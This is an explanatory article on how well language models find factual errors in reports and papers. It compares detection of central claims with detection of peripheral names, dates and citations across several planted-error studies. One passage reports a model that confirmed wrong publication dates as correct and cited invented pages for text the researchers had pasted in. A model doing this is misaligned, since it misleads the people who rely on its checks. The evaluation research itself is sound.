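# Why language models correct central claims but let peripheral factual errors pass

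## Central and peripheral errors, and the ways a checker can find them

Authors, editors and analysts now use large language models to find factual errors in reports and manuscripts. One suspected weakness is that the models catch mistakes in the main finding but miss a wrong name, date, attribution or reference. Some tests support this suspicion and others contradict it, but most don't separate how much a fact matters from how easily it can be checked.

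A central claim is a statement on which a document's main conclusion depends. A peripheral detail is a fact that could be wrong without changing that conclusion. This invented brief, of the sort a hospital manager might receive, has both:

> In 2021 Dr Helen Marsh of Northfield General Hospital ran a trial of follow-up phone calls for patients going home after heart failure. Within thirty days, 20% of patients with ordinary care were back in hospital, compared with 15% of those who got the calls, a reduction of a quarter. The calls began in the first week because many patients stop taking their tablets soon after they go home, as a paper by Okafor showed. The 2021 results justify offering the calls to every heart-failure patient.

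The recommendation depends on the fall from 20% to 15%. Few people would change their decision about the calls if they learned that Marsh worked at another hospital.

A tester could make five copies of the brief, each with a different mistake. Mistakes inserted to see whether a checker finds them are called planted errors. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used them to test systems that review scientific papers.

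| Planted error | Importance | Kind of fact | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reduction becomes "a third" | Central | Number | Arithmetic: 20% to 15% is a quarter |
| The 15% becomes 12%, and the reduction "two-fifths" to match | Central | Number | The trial's published results |
| The last sentence has 2019 in place of 2021 | Peripheral | Date | The first sentence |
| Northfield becomes Southgate | Peripheral | Name | The trial's published report |
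| Okafor's paper is really about missed appointments | Peripheral | Citation | Okafor's paper |

The wrong reduction and the clashing years are internal contradictions. They conflict with another passage or with simple arithmetic, so a checker can find them using the document alone. The other three are source-dependent errors. The copy with 12% and two-fifths is internally consistent, so a checker can find the error only by already knowing the trial's result or by opening the report.

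A model that checks every sentence equally could still catch the wrong reduction and miss the wrong hospital and the bad citation, if it could do division but had no information about the trial. This pattern therefore doesn't show that a model checks the main finding more closely. Such a model would also catch the trivial clash between the years but miss the 12%, even though that figure is central.

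### Importance, kind and checkability

A claim's importance depends on what the reader wants from the text. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had a model label each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important to the user's question, regardless of whether the claim was true. In one of their examples, the question is how many planets the solar system has. One faulty answer says nine, and another gets the count right but mixes up Earth and Venus in the order. The usual factuality scores, which break an answer into small claims and weight them all equally, are nearly the same for both answers. If the question were which planet is third from the Sun, the mistake about the order would matter more than the wrong count. Similarly, Northfield is the central fact in the brief for someone listing trials by hospital.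 For a paper that answers no single question, Teo and colleagues rank claims by their role in the argument, from main claims that support the core contributions down to low-impact statements that supplement secondary ones.

The importance of a claim is also easy to confuse with the size of the error in it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared claims in medical writing with their sources. It estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong and 8.0% had major errors. These figures exclude citation inaccuracy, such as misspelled authors and wrong page numbers. A major error usually means that the source does not support the claim. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Neither label measures how much the citing paper's conclusion depends on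 the claim. The Okafor citation would be a major error by this standard, but it is still peripheral.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors at three levels of severity (subtle, clear and blatant), but they warn that the same level can differ in difficulty between kinds of error. Even within one kind, errors labeled subtle can be easier to find than those labeled clear. Among the "general" errors, where a typo counts as subtle, the AI reviewers found 71% of the subtle errors and 45% of the clear ones in machine-learning papers.

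The kind of fact is the easiest of these properties to identify from the text, which is probably why testers so often sort by it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Wrong names of people, places, organisations and the like were the most common, with 57, and another 23 errors came from a Japanese character with the right sound but the wrong meaning. There were also 29 wrong values, 24 wrong dates, 15 errors of magnitude, such as two tons for 20,000 tons, and 11 wrong units or periods. These categories don't show which errors affected an article's main point. Writing "sales" instead of "operating profit" could undermine a story about a company's results, or it could be a minor error in the last paragraph.

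So a number can be peripheral. If the brief gave Northfield 410 beds, that figure could be wrong by half without changing the recommendation. A whole argument can also depend on a citation. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a one-paragraph letter about addiction among hospital patients. CBS News reported that later authors cited it more than 600 times, mostly as evidence that opioid addiction was rare, and that most of them left out that it concerned only hospitalised patients. In a paper arguing that opioids are safe for long-term back pain, that reference could be the main support for the central claim, and a reader would need the letter itself to see the problem.

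### Three routes to an error

A checker can use the text itself, its memory, or an outside source to catch a mistake. Memory here means the facts the model retained from training.

Iwamoto and colleagues similarly graded errors planted in newspaper text, separating those that the surrounding context exposes, those that also require world knowledge, and those that are hard to find even with that knowledge. Without any outside source, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best on errors that context alone could expose. It did much worse on errors that required world knowledge, which made up most of the test.

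The kind of error does affect how easy it is to check, but largely because some kinds are less plausible than others. The same model was relatively good at catching wrong units and misplaced digits, even when the context alone wasn't enough to reveal the error, probably because these slips produce absurd values. A reader doesn't need a reference book to see that the heaviest person on record did not weigh 635 grams. The planted years, by contrast, were never more than five years off, so they looked ordinary.

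It is therefore risky to judge how hard an error is to find by what kind of error it is. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers* (2026), a benchmark built on financial documents, puts incorrect dates among the errors that non-experts can detect, separate from errors that require financial knowledge and errors that require reasoning over the whole document. Some wrong dates are that easy to detect, but if the hospital brief had 2019 in both places, no layperson would find the error, and neither would an expert who had not followed the trial.

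How many errors a checker can catch from memory depends on the subject. Zubeldia and colleagues had a model classify the citation errors they had planted. It judged that someone familiar with the field could reject 14 of 45 errors in machine-learning papers and 4 of 45 in astrophysics papers without opening the cited paper. One such error in machine learning is crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper. One checker may recall a fact that another has to look up. No model can recall which hospital ran the Northfield trial, because the trial is invented, but many models might know which hospital ran a famous one.

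Information from a model's training can also hide a claim's lack of support in the source. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) tests models that check a text against its source. The models had trouble detecting additions that were true but absent from the source. Detection rose to 88.1% when false statements replaced the true additions, which suggests that information from training had hidden the lack of support. The Okafor citation poses the same problem. Many patients do stop taking their tablets, so the sentence seems correct, and only a checker that judges it solely against what Okafor wrote will find the error.

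### Finding, correcting and repeating an error

A model can find an error and be unable to fix it. *MEDEC* (2024), a test built on clinical notes, separates three tasks: deciding whether a note contains an error, identifying the sentence, and writing a corrected one (replacing methotrexate with prednisone, for instance). *MedErrBench* (2026) divides the work in much the same way. This split is needed for cases like the hospital brief, where a checker can work out that 20%, 15% and "a third" are inconsistent but can't tell from the brief alone which is wrong. The true rate with the calls might be a little over 13%, which would make "a third" correct. Likewise, a checker can see that the years conflict but not which one is wrong.

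A vague complaint should not count as finding an error. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) points out that an AI review of a scientific paper can raise a general concern about a figure without stating that the figure contradicts another part of the paper. The researchers therefore had a panel of two models judge, separately from the main grading, whether each review stated the contradiction. By this standard, "the size of the effect needs more justification" would not count as finding the wrong reduction.

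A checker can fail to mention an error or, worse, confirm it as correct. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers added deliberate errors to a table of facts that people had extracted from documents, then asked a model to review it. The model confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct. It also accepted three of four random pieces of text that the researchers had pasted in, and for two it cited pages they had supposedly come from.

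Repeating an error without comment is a different case, because the model is usually doing another task at the time. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) follows models that write new articles from earlier generated ones. In one sample, every new article contained the complete false statement without rejecting it, whether or not the researchers had first removed details of the error from the earlier articles. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the medical field, describes models elaborating on false details in simulated patient cases. Prompts designed to prevent this made it less frequent but did not eliminate it. These failures are a problem for anyone who relies on the output, but they are weaker evidence about checking, since a model that repeats "Southgate" in a summary might still question it when asked to find errors.

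### Detection rate, false alarms and precision

A longer document might contain 100 checkable statements, of which 90 are correct and ten are planted errors. A model might flag nine of them as wrong, including six of the planted errors and three correct statements.

Suppose a model checks 100 statements, 10 of which are false, and reports nine as errors, of which six are false and three are correct. Its detection rate, or recall, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its false alarm rate is 3 out of 90, or about 3%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are right, is 6 out of 9, or about 67%. The detection rate means little by itself, because a model that reported all 100 statements would have a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 10%.

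Iwamoto and colleagues planted errors in newspaper text and tested whether GPT-5.4 could mark the exact words that were wrong. Of what it marked, 78.7% was actually wrong (its precision), but it found only 38.8% of the errors (its detection rate). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 52.0%. On 147 real corrections from the newspaper, its F1 score was 16.9%, so results on planted errors may overstate a checker's ability.

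Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of clearly false reports among all those a system made on papers with no planted errors. It was below 10% for most systems. The nearest equivalent in the invented count is 3 out of 9, or 33%, rather than the 3%.

Suppose that five of the ten planted errors were central and the model found four of them, but it found only two of the five peripheral ones. Detection rates of 80% and 40% fit the suspicion, but they would also appear if the central errors happened to be bad arithmetic and the peripheral ones were names that the model had no way to look up.

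In *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, Baker and Anderson (1981) tested how well human readers notice both kinds of error. They gave 90 college students short history passages, some with a contradiction in a paragraph's main point and others with one in a detail. In the main-point version of one passage, the opening sentence was about an economy marked by poverty, but the rest of the paragraph was about flourishing trade and farming. In the detail version, a sentence about the government-owned textile industry came right after a statement that all industries were private. The students identified the faulty sentence roughly two-thirds of the time in both conditions.

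Importance appeared to make no difference. But the false main point conflicted with almost every other sentence in its paragraph, while the false detail conflicted with only one, so the main point should have been easier to catch regardless of its importance. Also, 41% of the students who found the false detail mistook it for a main idea, which makes the contrast between main points and details even less clear.

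A test of whether importance itself raises a language model's scrutiny has to compare two errors of the same kind that are equally plausible and can be detected in the same way, one in a central claim and the other in a peripheral detail. If importance does raise scrutiny, the model should find the central error more often.

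## Whether detection falls with distance from the main claim

In the most direct test so far, Teo and colleagues planted contradictions at different places in the arguments of machine-learning papers. Every review system they tried missed more of the contradictions that were further from a main claim. The best system found 73% of the contradictions in main claims and 21% of those four steps away.

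That is a large drop, and it fits the suspicion that models let small errors pass. But the errors near a main claim may have been easier to notice, so the drop doesn't show that models read main claims more carefully. In other tests, models often missed errors in the main finding.

### Errors placed by claim distance

The researchers, who work at the company Sakana AI, began by planting errors in random sentences. Some errors reversed a claim in the abstract and others altered a minor implementation detail, and the researchers didn't want to give the two equal weight. They therefore had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro map each paper's argument. The points on the map are claims, evidence, methods, theorems and experimental details, and the links mostly show which point supports which. A statement's claim distance is the number of links between it and the nearest main claim. A main claim has distance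 0, a result that directly supports it has distance 1, and the settings of the experiment behind that result might have distance 2.

The researchers mapped 257 papers from five AI conferences. In each paper, they picked one random point at each distance from the main claim, and GPT-4.1 rewrote that point's paragraph to contradict it. They put each rewritten paragraph into its own copy of the paper, which gave 1,164 copies with one planted error each.

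One of the papers proposes a way to protect CLIP, a model that links images and text, against images altered to fool it. In the altered copy of the paper, the claim at distance 0 that CLIP can defend itself with its own image encoder becomes a claim that it can't. At distance 1, a method that needs no training becomes one that needs a lot. The error at distance 3 is in a paragraph of settings, where the number of defensive steps changes from 2 to 5, a threshold changes from 0.2 to 0.5, and a few other values also change.

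The systems then reviewed the papers, and OpenAI's o3 judged whether each review had caught the contradiction. It was a slightly strict judge. On 50 reviews that the researchers had confirmed as detections, it recognised about 87%, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than these:

| System (model) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review, four reviews (Claude Sonnet 4) | 73.4% | 47.2% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 21.5% | 15.2% | 38.9% |
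| Multi-Layered Review, one review (Claude Sonnet 4) | 60.8% | 32.4% | 19.6% | 14.5% | 12.9% | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| LLM-Review (Claude Sonnet 4) | 35.4% | 22.8% | 7.8% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| LLM-Review (GPT-4.1) | 14.6% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0% |
| AI Reviewer (o4-mini) | 11.2% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| AgentReview (GPT-4o) | 14.8% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

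The columns show claim distance. Multi-Layered Review, the researchers' own system, goes through a paper three times before it produces a review. In its four-review version, an error counts as found if any of the four reviews mentions it. LLM-Review uses a single prompt, while AI Reviewer and AgentReview each generate several reviews.

The detection rate falls at every step from distance 0 to distance 4 in every row. Beyond distance 4, there are too few papers to say much. Only 18 papers had a point at distance 6, and the 38.9% rate there represents seven detected errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 61%, so the apparent recovery is uncertain. Only six copies had errors at distance 7 or 8, and the best system found none of them.

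Some of the decline in detection could come from how much of each paper the systems read. With GPT-4.1, LLM-Review cut off each paper after 6,500 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words, and experimental details often come late in a paper. But with Claude Sonnet 4 and no cut-off, its detection rate still fell from 35% to 7% by distance 4. Multi-Layered Review used at most ten pages of main text in this test, so it could not find errors in appendices. AI Reviewer and AgentReview did process the appendices, and their rates also fell, although they started so low that they had little room to fall.

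The agreement between systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all reviewed the same planted errors. If the errors further from the main claim were harder to find for reasons unrelated to importance, every system's detection rate would still fall with distance.

Claim distance is also an imperfect measure of importance. The claim that the CLIP method needs no training has distance 1, even though it is one of the method's selling points. The best system missed more than half of the errors at this distance, so a good part of the decline happens among statements that few people would call peripheral. A distant statement can also be essential. Another paper describes a program that imitates radar images and had to be differentiable so that a model could be trained through it. The statement that it is differentiable has distance 5. GPT-4.1 changed this to say that the program was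 not differentiable and was unsuitable for such training, which would defeat its purpose.

### Claim errors and local edits

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorted planted errors by type instead of distance. Some were false claims, such as a theorem missing a necessary condition. Others were broken steps in a proof or flaws in an experiment, such as reporting only the best of several runs. The rest were local edits to symbols and numbers, such as changing a plus sign to a minus or a sample of 100 to a sample of 10.

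The best setup tested was GPT-5.5 running OpenAIReview, an open-source program that checks a paper one passage at a time against a running summary of what came before. On 24 papers from eight fields, this setup found 85% of the experimental errors, 83% of the false claims, 70% of the reasoning errors and 47% of the local edits. The confidence intervals for false claims (75% to 90%) and local edits (34% to 61%) don't overlap.

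When given a single prompt instead of the program, GPT-5.5 found 67% of the false claims and 46% of the local edits. The passage-by-passage check therefore helped considerably in finding false claims but barely helped in finding altered symbols and numbers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the running summary adds little when a reader can spot the error within a single equation.

However, a local edit isn't always a peripheral error. Flipping a sign in the main theorem, for example, could ruin the paper.

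The test also leaves out many of the errors that the suspicion is about. Before the errors were planted, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, discarded edits that looked like typos and kept others only if they conflicted with something else in the paper or were plain flaws in method. A new name for the hospital in the invented brief would have failed this screening, as would a changed setting that the paper mentions only once. The 47% is therefore a rate for small errors that a careful reader could find from the text. The rate would probably be lower for peripheral errors in general, many of which are source-dependent.

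Weaker models don't clearly show the same gap. Four cheaper models, running the same program on all 74 papers, found 49% to 68% of local edits, depending on the type, and about 49% of both false claims and experimental errors. On those figures, local edits were slightly easier to find. But the breakdown by type is missing 970 of the 9,285 results in the overall total. The number of detected errors is the same in both, so all 970 must be misses. If all of them were local edits, the combined rate for local edits would drop from 56% to 39%, below the rate for claims, so the figures are compatible with a gap in either direction.

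### Central errors that models miss

If models check the main finding closely, a wrong number in the abstract should be one of the first errors they catch. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested this on 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The manuscripts contained 145 planted errors. In some, a headline number contradicted the results, such as an abstract reporting a 2.5-fold speed-up where the results reported 2.25. In others, a sentence reversed a trend, for example by saying that accuracy fell as a network got deeper when the tables showed it rising. Alharbi left the conflicting evidence in place and checked that a reviewer could in principle detect each error. Two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the manuscripts three times under each condition, with and without the figures.

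Given an ordinary request for a review, Qwen found 1% of the altered numbers from the text alone and 3% with the figures as well. Pixtral found 36% and 20%, respectively. Neither model found any reversed trends.

The models did best on invalid statistical claims, such as "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". By the usual convention, a p-value above 0.05 is not significant. Given only the text, Pixtral found 67% of these errors and Qwen found 28%. Both halves of this contradiction are in the same sentence, whereas a number in the abstract may conflict with a table several pages later. Another possible explanation for the missed errors, besides importance, is that these models rarely compared passages that were far apart.

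A second prompt included instructions to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and the claims about figures against the images. Across both models, the share of all planted errors detected rose from 12.1% to 22.2%, so the models had missed some errors that they could find when told to look. But they still missed 78%, even though the instructions described several of the planted errors quite closely.

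Alharbi planted no matching set of peripheral errors, so these results can't rule out that detection falls with distance from the main claim. A model that finds 1% of wrong headline numbers might find an even smaller share of wrong dates. The results do count against the idea that models reliably catch errors in the main finding. One weakness of the test is that Pixtral proposed the errors, was one of the reviewers and judged what the reviews had found, though a human check of 63 of its judgements agreed with 92% of them.

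Stronger models have also missed many central errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in machine-learning papers, each meant to invalidate a key claim. They asked five models to find the error and let each name ten suspect passages. GPT-5 did best, and its passages included the error 39.1% of the time, or 19.2% with three passages.

In the test by Xi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 21.5% with ten passages. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 73% at distance 0 in the test by Teo and colleagues. The two studies scored detection differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of errors they used. Xi and colleagues filtered out trivial edits and kept errors that would challenge a model, while many of the contradictions at distance 0 state the opposite of what the paper set out to show.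 A high detection rate for obvious central errors is therefore weak evidence that models catch subtle ones.

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered the reasoning behind the most important finding in each of nearly 150 AI papers, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause or by weakening a result that the conclusion depended on. They used a different measure of detection, comparing automatic reviews of the altered and original versions. The altered versions did not receive significantly more negative reviews, significantly lower scores or significantly more comments on soundness. This is weaker evidence about individual errors, because averaging could hide a few correct detections, but it is a poor result for systems meant to judge whether a paper's conclusions follow.

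Real mistakes seem to be even harder to detect. Teo and colleagues also ran their best system on 211 papers whose authors had withdrawn them and explained the error in a comment. The system raised a problem similar to the one explained in 26% of cases and exactly the same problem in 16%. Both rates are far below 73%, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, because many of the papers were in mathematics or physics and some were much longer than the conference papers the system was designed for.

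### Tests with newer models

All of these systems predate the strongest models of December 2026, so their detection rates are weak evidence of what the best current model would find. More recent studies suggest that the absolute rates have risen. Zubeldia and colleagues planted numerical errors in papers, including small mismatches between the abstract and the body. GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt found 80% of these errors in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning. The detection rates of 1% and 36% for altered headline numbers are clearly not an upper limit for language models.

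Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, more than any other system, and the weakest commercial tool found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

Neither study sorted its errors by distance from the main claim. Zubeldia and colleagues found that detection usually rises with severity. Their most severe "general" errors are contradictions between the abstract and the body, and the mildest are typos. This resembles detection falling with distance from the main claim, but severity in their test combines the size of an error with its place in the paper. It is still unknown whether the pattern persists in stronger models.

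### Redundancy as an explanation

An error in a main point can conflict with more of the text than an error in a detail, as in Baker and Anderson's history passages. A paper usually states its main claim in the abstract, introduction, results and conclusion, so reversing it in one place contradicts the others. An experimental setting may appear only once, in which case nothing else in the paper conflicts with a wrong value.

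This could produce a slope even if a model read every sentence with equal care. Suppose that a checker has a 20% chance of noticing any one conflict, and that these chances are independent. If an error conflicts with *k* other passages, the chance of noticing at least one of the conflicts is

1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>

| Conflicting passages (*k*) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 20% |
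| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 6 | 74% |

The 20% is invented, and real conflicts are not independent, since a model that overlooks one may overlook others for the same reason. Even so, if a typical error conflicted with six passages at distance 0, three at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 4, this checker would find 74%, 49%, 36% and 20% of the errors. These rates are close to the 73%, 47%, 32% and 21% that Teo and colleagues found for the best system.

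Some of the distant errors could well be impossible to detect from the paper alone because of how the researchers made them. GPT-4.1 had to contradict a description of the point on the map, but the reviewing systems never received that description. The procedure also includes no check that another passage still conflicts with the rewritten paragraph. In the CLIP paper, for example, five defensive steps and a threshold of 0.5 look like ordinary settings. If the paper gives these settings nowhere else, no reader could find the error without the original, and the supposed contradiction is a source-dependent error. Teo and colleagues don't report how many of their distant errors are like this.

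A reversed main claim is also easier to detect for a reason unrelated to repetition. Authors don't normally say that the method they are proposing doesn't work, so a reviewer could notice the reversal from the abstract alone, whereas a changed threshold wouldn't look odd.

The other studies suggest that redundancy matters, but they also show that it can't explain everything. The strongest support for redundancy comes from the seven errors in Litvak's test that no system caught. In all seven, a passage had been deleted from the paper, which left no false statement to conflict with anything else. One deleted passage included the authors' assurance that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Readers need that assurance to judge whether the authors picked out favourable results, but its importance wasn't enough to make any system flag that it was missing.

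On the other hand, Nguyen and colleagues screened out most edits that didn't conflict with any other passage, and GPT-5.5 still found far fewer local edits than false claims, so a complete lack of conflicting passages can't explain the gap. False claims might conflict with more passages than local edits do, or an altered subscript might be harder to spot than an altered sentence. The study didn't separate these possibilities.

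Neither model in Alharbi's test detected the reversed trends, even though the tables still contradicted them. This shows another limit, since under the formula extra conflicts raise the overall chance of detection only if the checker has some chance of detecting each one.

### Errors that a review leaves out

A model might also detect an error far from the main claim but not report it. A checker's reporting threshold is how certain it must be of a problem, or how serious it must rate the problem, before reporting it. Review systems often have instructions that raise this threshold for small errors.

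Teo and colleagues told their system that pointing out minor issues was helpful, but that major issues, those critical to the main contributions, mattered more. They directed it to read the title, abstract, introduction and conclusions, among other parts, on its first pass. They also asked it to "pick out a few points to focus on" before it produced the final review. A reviewer that followed these instructions would have good reason to leave out an incorrect step count, even if it had noticed the error.

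Four reviews found more errors than one at every distance up to 6. At distance 4, the detection rate rose from 13% with one review to 21% with four. A single review therefore leaves out errors that the same model can report on another attempt. The figures don't show whether the model missed those errors the first time or noticed them but raised other points.

Developers have a practical reason to keep the threshold for flagging errors high. After Nguyen and colleagues released OpenAIReview, users voted down 283 of its comments. A model that sorted these by likely reason classed 49 as valid but trivial and 109 as false alarms. The program's instructions already told the reviewing model not to flag trivial observations that any reader in the field would immediately resolve. They also told it to check for sign errors and inconsistent numbers, so a high threshold can't easily explain all the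 local edits it missed. A high threshold might better explain a failure to flag a wrong date or a misspelled name, which the instructions don't mention.

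## How often wrong citations, names and dates are found

Models find far fewer wrong citations than wrong numbers. Zubeldia and colleagues planted both kinds of error in recent research papers. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 79.5% of the numerical errors and 18.2% of the citation errors. In machine learning, it found 91.1% and 57.8%.

The gap in astrophysics is about as large as the drop that Teo and colleagues measured between main claims and statements four steps away, but it has a simpler explanation than importance. A reader could find the numerical errors by comparing two parts of the paper or doing some arithmetic, but would need to know the cited paper to reject most of the citation errors. Tests with names and dates mostly support this explanation, since models do best when something on the page looks wrong. In one exception, a model approved the wrong dates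 even though it had been given the sources.

### Wrong citations and wrong numbers

Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 astrophysics papers from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from 15 July 2026. Every tested model's training data ended before these dates, so no model could have memorised the papers. Each paper had one clean copy, for counting false alarms, and three altered copies with four errors each: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one "general" error, which could be anything from a typo to a contradiction between the abstract and the body. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors.

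A language model proposed each edit, and a program rejected any that added, removed or changed a reference. Every citation therefore still pointed to the original paper, and the error was in what the sentence claimed about that paper. One subtle edit changed 14.3%, a probability taken from an earlier study of planets, to 16.5%. A clear one credited computer simulations with something that the cited paper had found by observation. A blatant one turned an upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons into a lower limit. The set contains no misspelled author names, wrong publication years or invented references, so the 18.2% does not measure how often those are detected.

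The numerical errors conflicted with another passage or with arithmetic. One paper described a 200-fold speed-up, from about 13 hours to 4 minutes. The altered copy gave 6 minutes, but 13 hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes. In another paper, the altered abstract had 140 dwarf galaxies, while the body still had 14. Comparing the detection rates for numbers and citations therefore mostly means comparing errors that contradict the paper itself with errors that can only be found by checking a source.

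The researchers also did not match severity across kinds of error. In astrophysics, the ten stronger systems found on average 54% of the subtle numerical errors and only 24% of the blatant citation errors. The gap is less damning than it looks, because a sentence that reverses a cited conclusion can read smoothly, while a mismatch in the second decimal place is obvious to anyone who compares the two passages.

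### Knowledge and instructions

The table gives rounded detection rates for some of the twelve systems. The shortest prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report. The checklist had 471 words and named the four kinds of error, and the detailed instructions had 5,946 words. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Claude Opus 4.7. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, retrieves and reads cited papers.

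| System | Citations, astrophysics | Numbers, astrophysics | Citations, machine learning | Numbers, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22% | 80% | 29% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5, checklist | 29% | 89% | 42% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 18% | 80% | 58% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9% | 56% | 13% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 21% | 79% | 58% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 11% | 58% | 27% | 58% |
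| Claude Code, detailed | 27% | 91% | 60% | 87% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 53% | 91% |

Each rate is based on about 45 errors. GPT-5.5's 18%, for example, is 8 out of 44. Most of the citation rates are uncertain by around 10 percentage points either way, so small differences in the table mean little.

With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found three times as large a share of the citation errors in machine learning as in astrophysics, while Skepthical hardly improved.

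One reason is that familiarity with the field could expose more of the citation errors in machine learning, 14 of 45 against 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The rest either required the cited paper, for instance where the edit had dropped a condition or changed a number, or were borderline. This difference could have raised the detection rate even if the models knew both literatures equally well, so the researchers calculated how much of the gain it explained. Taken together, the three models with detailed instructions found 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning, a gain of 30.7 points. If the machine-learning errors had come in the same proportions as the astrophysics ones, the models would have found 39.6%. The mix of errors therefore accounts for 7.8 points, about a quarter of the gain. The other 22.9 points came from higher detection rates within every group,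 including the errors that supposedly required the cited paper.

The researchers conclude that the models know the machine-learning literature better. This is plausible, but the evidence has two weak points. Claude sorted the errors into these groups in a single pass. Also, Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in astrophysics while Gemini 3.1 Pro planted those in machine learning, and Gemini's may have been more conspicuous. Skepthical's steady rate is only weak evidence against this. More conspicuous errors should have helped it as well, but it often failed to check the relevant sentence at all, and then it would have missed even a conspicuous error.

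Detailed instructions also helped, and they helped most where the models knew enough about the cited papers to check the citations. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 detected 29% of citation errors with the one-sentence request and 58% with the detailed instructions, while Claude Opus 4.7 went from 13% to 58%. With the short request, the models therefore left out of their referee reports many citation errors that they could find without opening another paper. In astrophysics, the detailed instructions made no clear difference to GPT-5.5, and Claude reached only 21%.

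A model can also catch more errors by guessing more, so the clean copies are useful for checking false alarms. Of the problems GPT-5.5 reported in clean astrophysics papers, 9% were clearly false with the one-sentence prompt, 17% with the checklist and 3% with the detailed instructions. In machine learning, the shares were 9%, 21% and 13%. The checklist's slightly higher detection rate for wrong citations in astrophysics came with many more false alarms.

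Most of those extra false alarms concerned mathematics. Across the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematical complaints about clean astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those about machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. The overall false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust a report of a wrong citation.

Language models did much of the scoring, but programs checked the numerical and mathematical complaints about clean papers. Correlations between the model judges were at least 0.90 on whether a review had found a planted error, but only 0.32 to 0.58 on whether a general complaint about a clean paper was false. One of the researchers checked the 132 detection verdicts for one astrophysics paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had counted an error as found and the researcher disagreed, so the published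 detection rates may be slightly too high.

### Opening the cited papers

A checker with access to the cited source should find wrong citations more easily. Claude Code could run programs and download papers from the preprint server arXiv. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers and found 91% of the numerical errors, more than any other system given the same instructions. However, it never retrieved a cited paper, and it found 27% of the citation errors.

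Skepthical follows a set procedure for checking citations. One model picks out the most important statements that rely on references, one for every ten thousand characters of the paper and at most ten. A program downloads the cited papers, and another model judges each statement using only the paper cited for it. A second pass adds at most three more statements that look suspicious. Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, 20 percentage points more than Claude Code, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

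Reading the cited papers explains only part of that lead. Skepthical found 21 of the 45 citation errors, but only 11 of them appeared in the part of its reviews that reports on the retrieved papers. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, so it has more chances to notice an error than Claude Code has with one model. A fairer estimate of what the retrieval step caught is about 11 in 45, or 24%, though this breakdown also comes from a single pass by Claude.

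When the retrieval step missed an error, it was usually because the system had never selected the sentence for checking. Importance can affect whether an error is found here, because the selection step is designed to pick the most important statements. A wrong citation in a passing remark may never reach the model that reads the source. But the developers chose this rule to limit costs, so it isn't evidence that a model reading a whole paper would skip the same sentences without such a rule.

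Retrieval gave no advantage on machine learning papers. Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors, while three of the systems in the table found 58% to 60% without being required to open any sources. When the literature is well known, a model's memory can apparently catch about as many citation errors as a retrieval step that covers a dozen statements.

### Names and dates in newspaper text

Testers seldom plant wrong names and dates in research papers, so papers are a poor place to study these errors. Such errors are common in practice, though. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted Nikkei corrections and found that about a third were for wrong names or same-sounding characters, and a tenth were for wrong dates. They later sorted 122 corrections from January 2024 to July 2026 and found almost the same shares, 34% and 8%.

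Corrections record only the errors that somebody noticed. People whose names a newspaper gets wrong have reason to complain, but few readers would check a company's capital. Wrong names may therefore make up a smaller share of all printed errors than of corrected ones.

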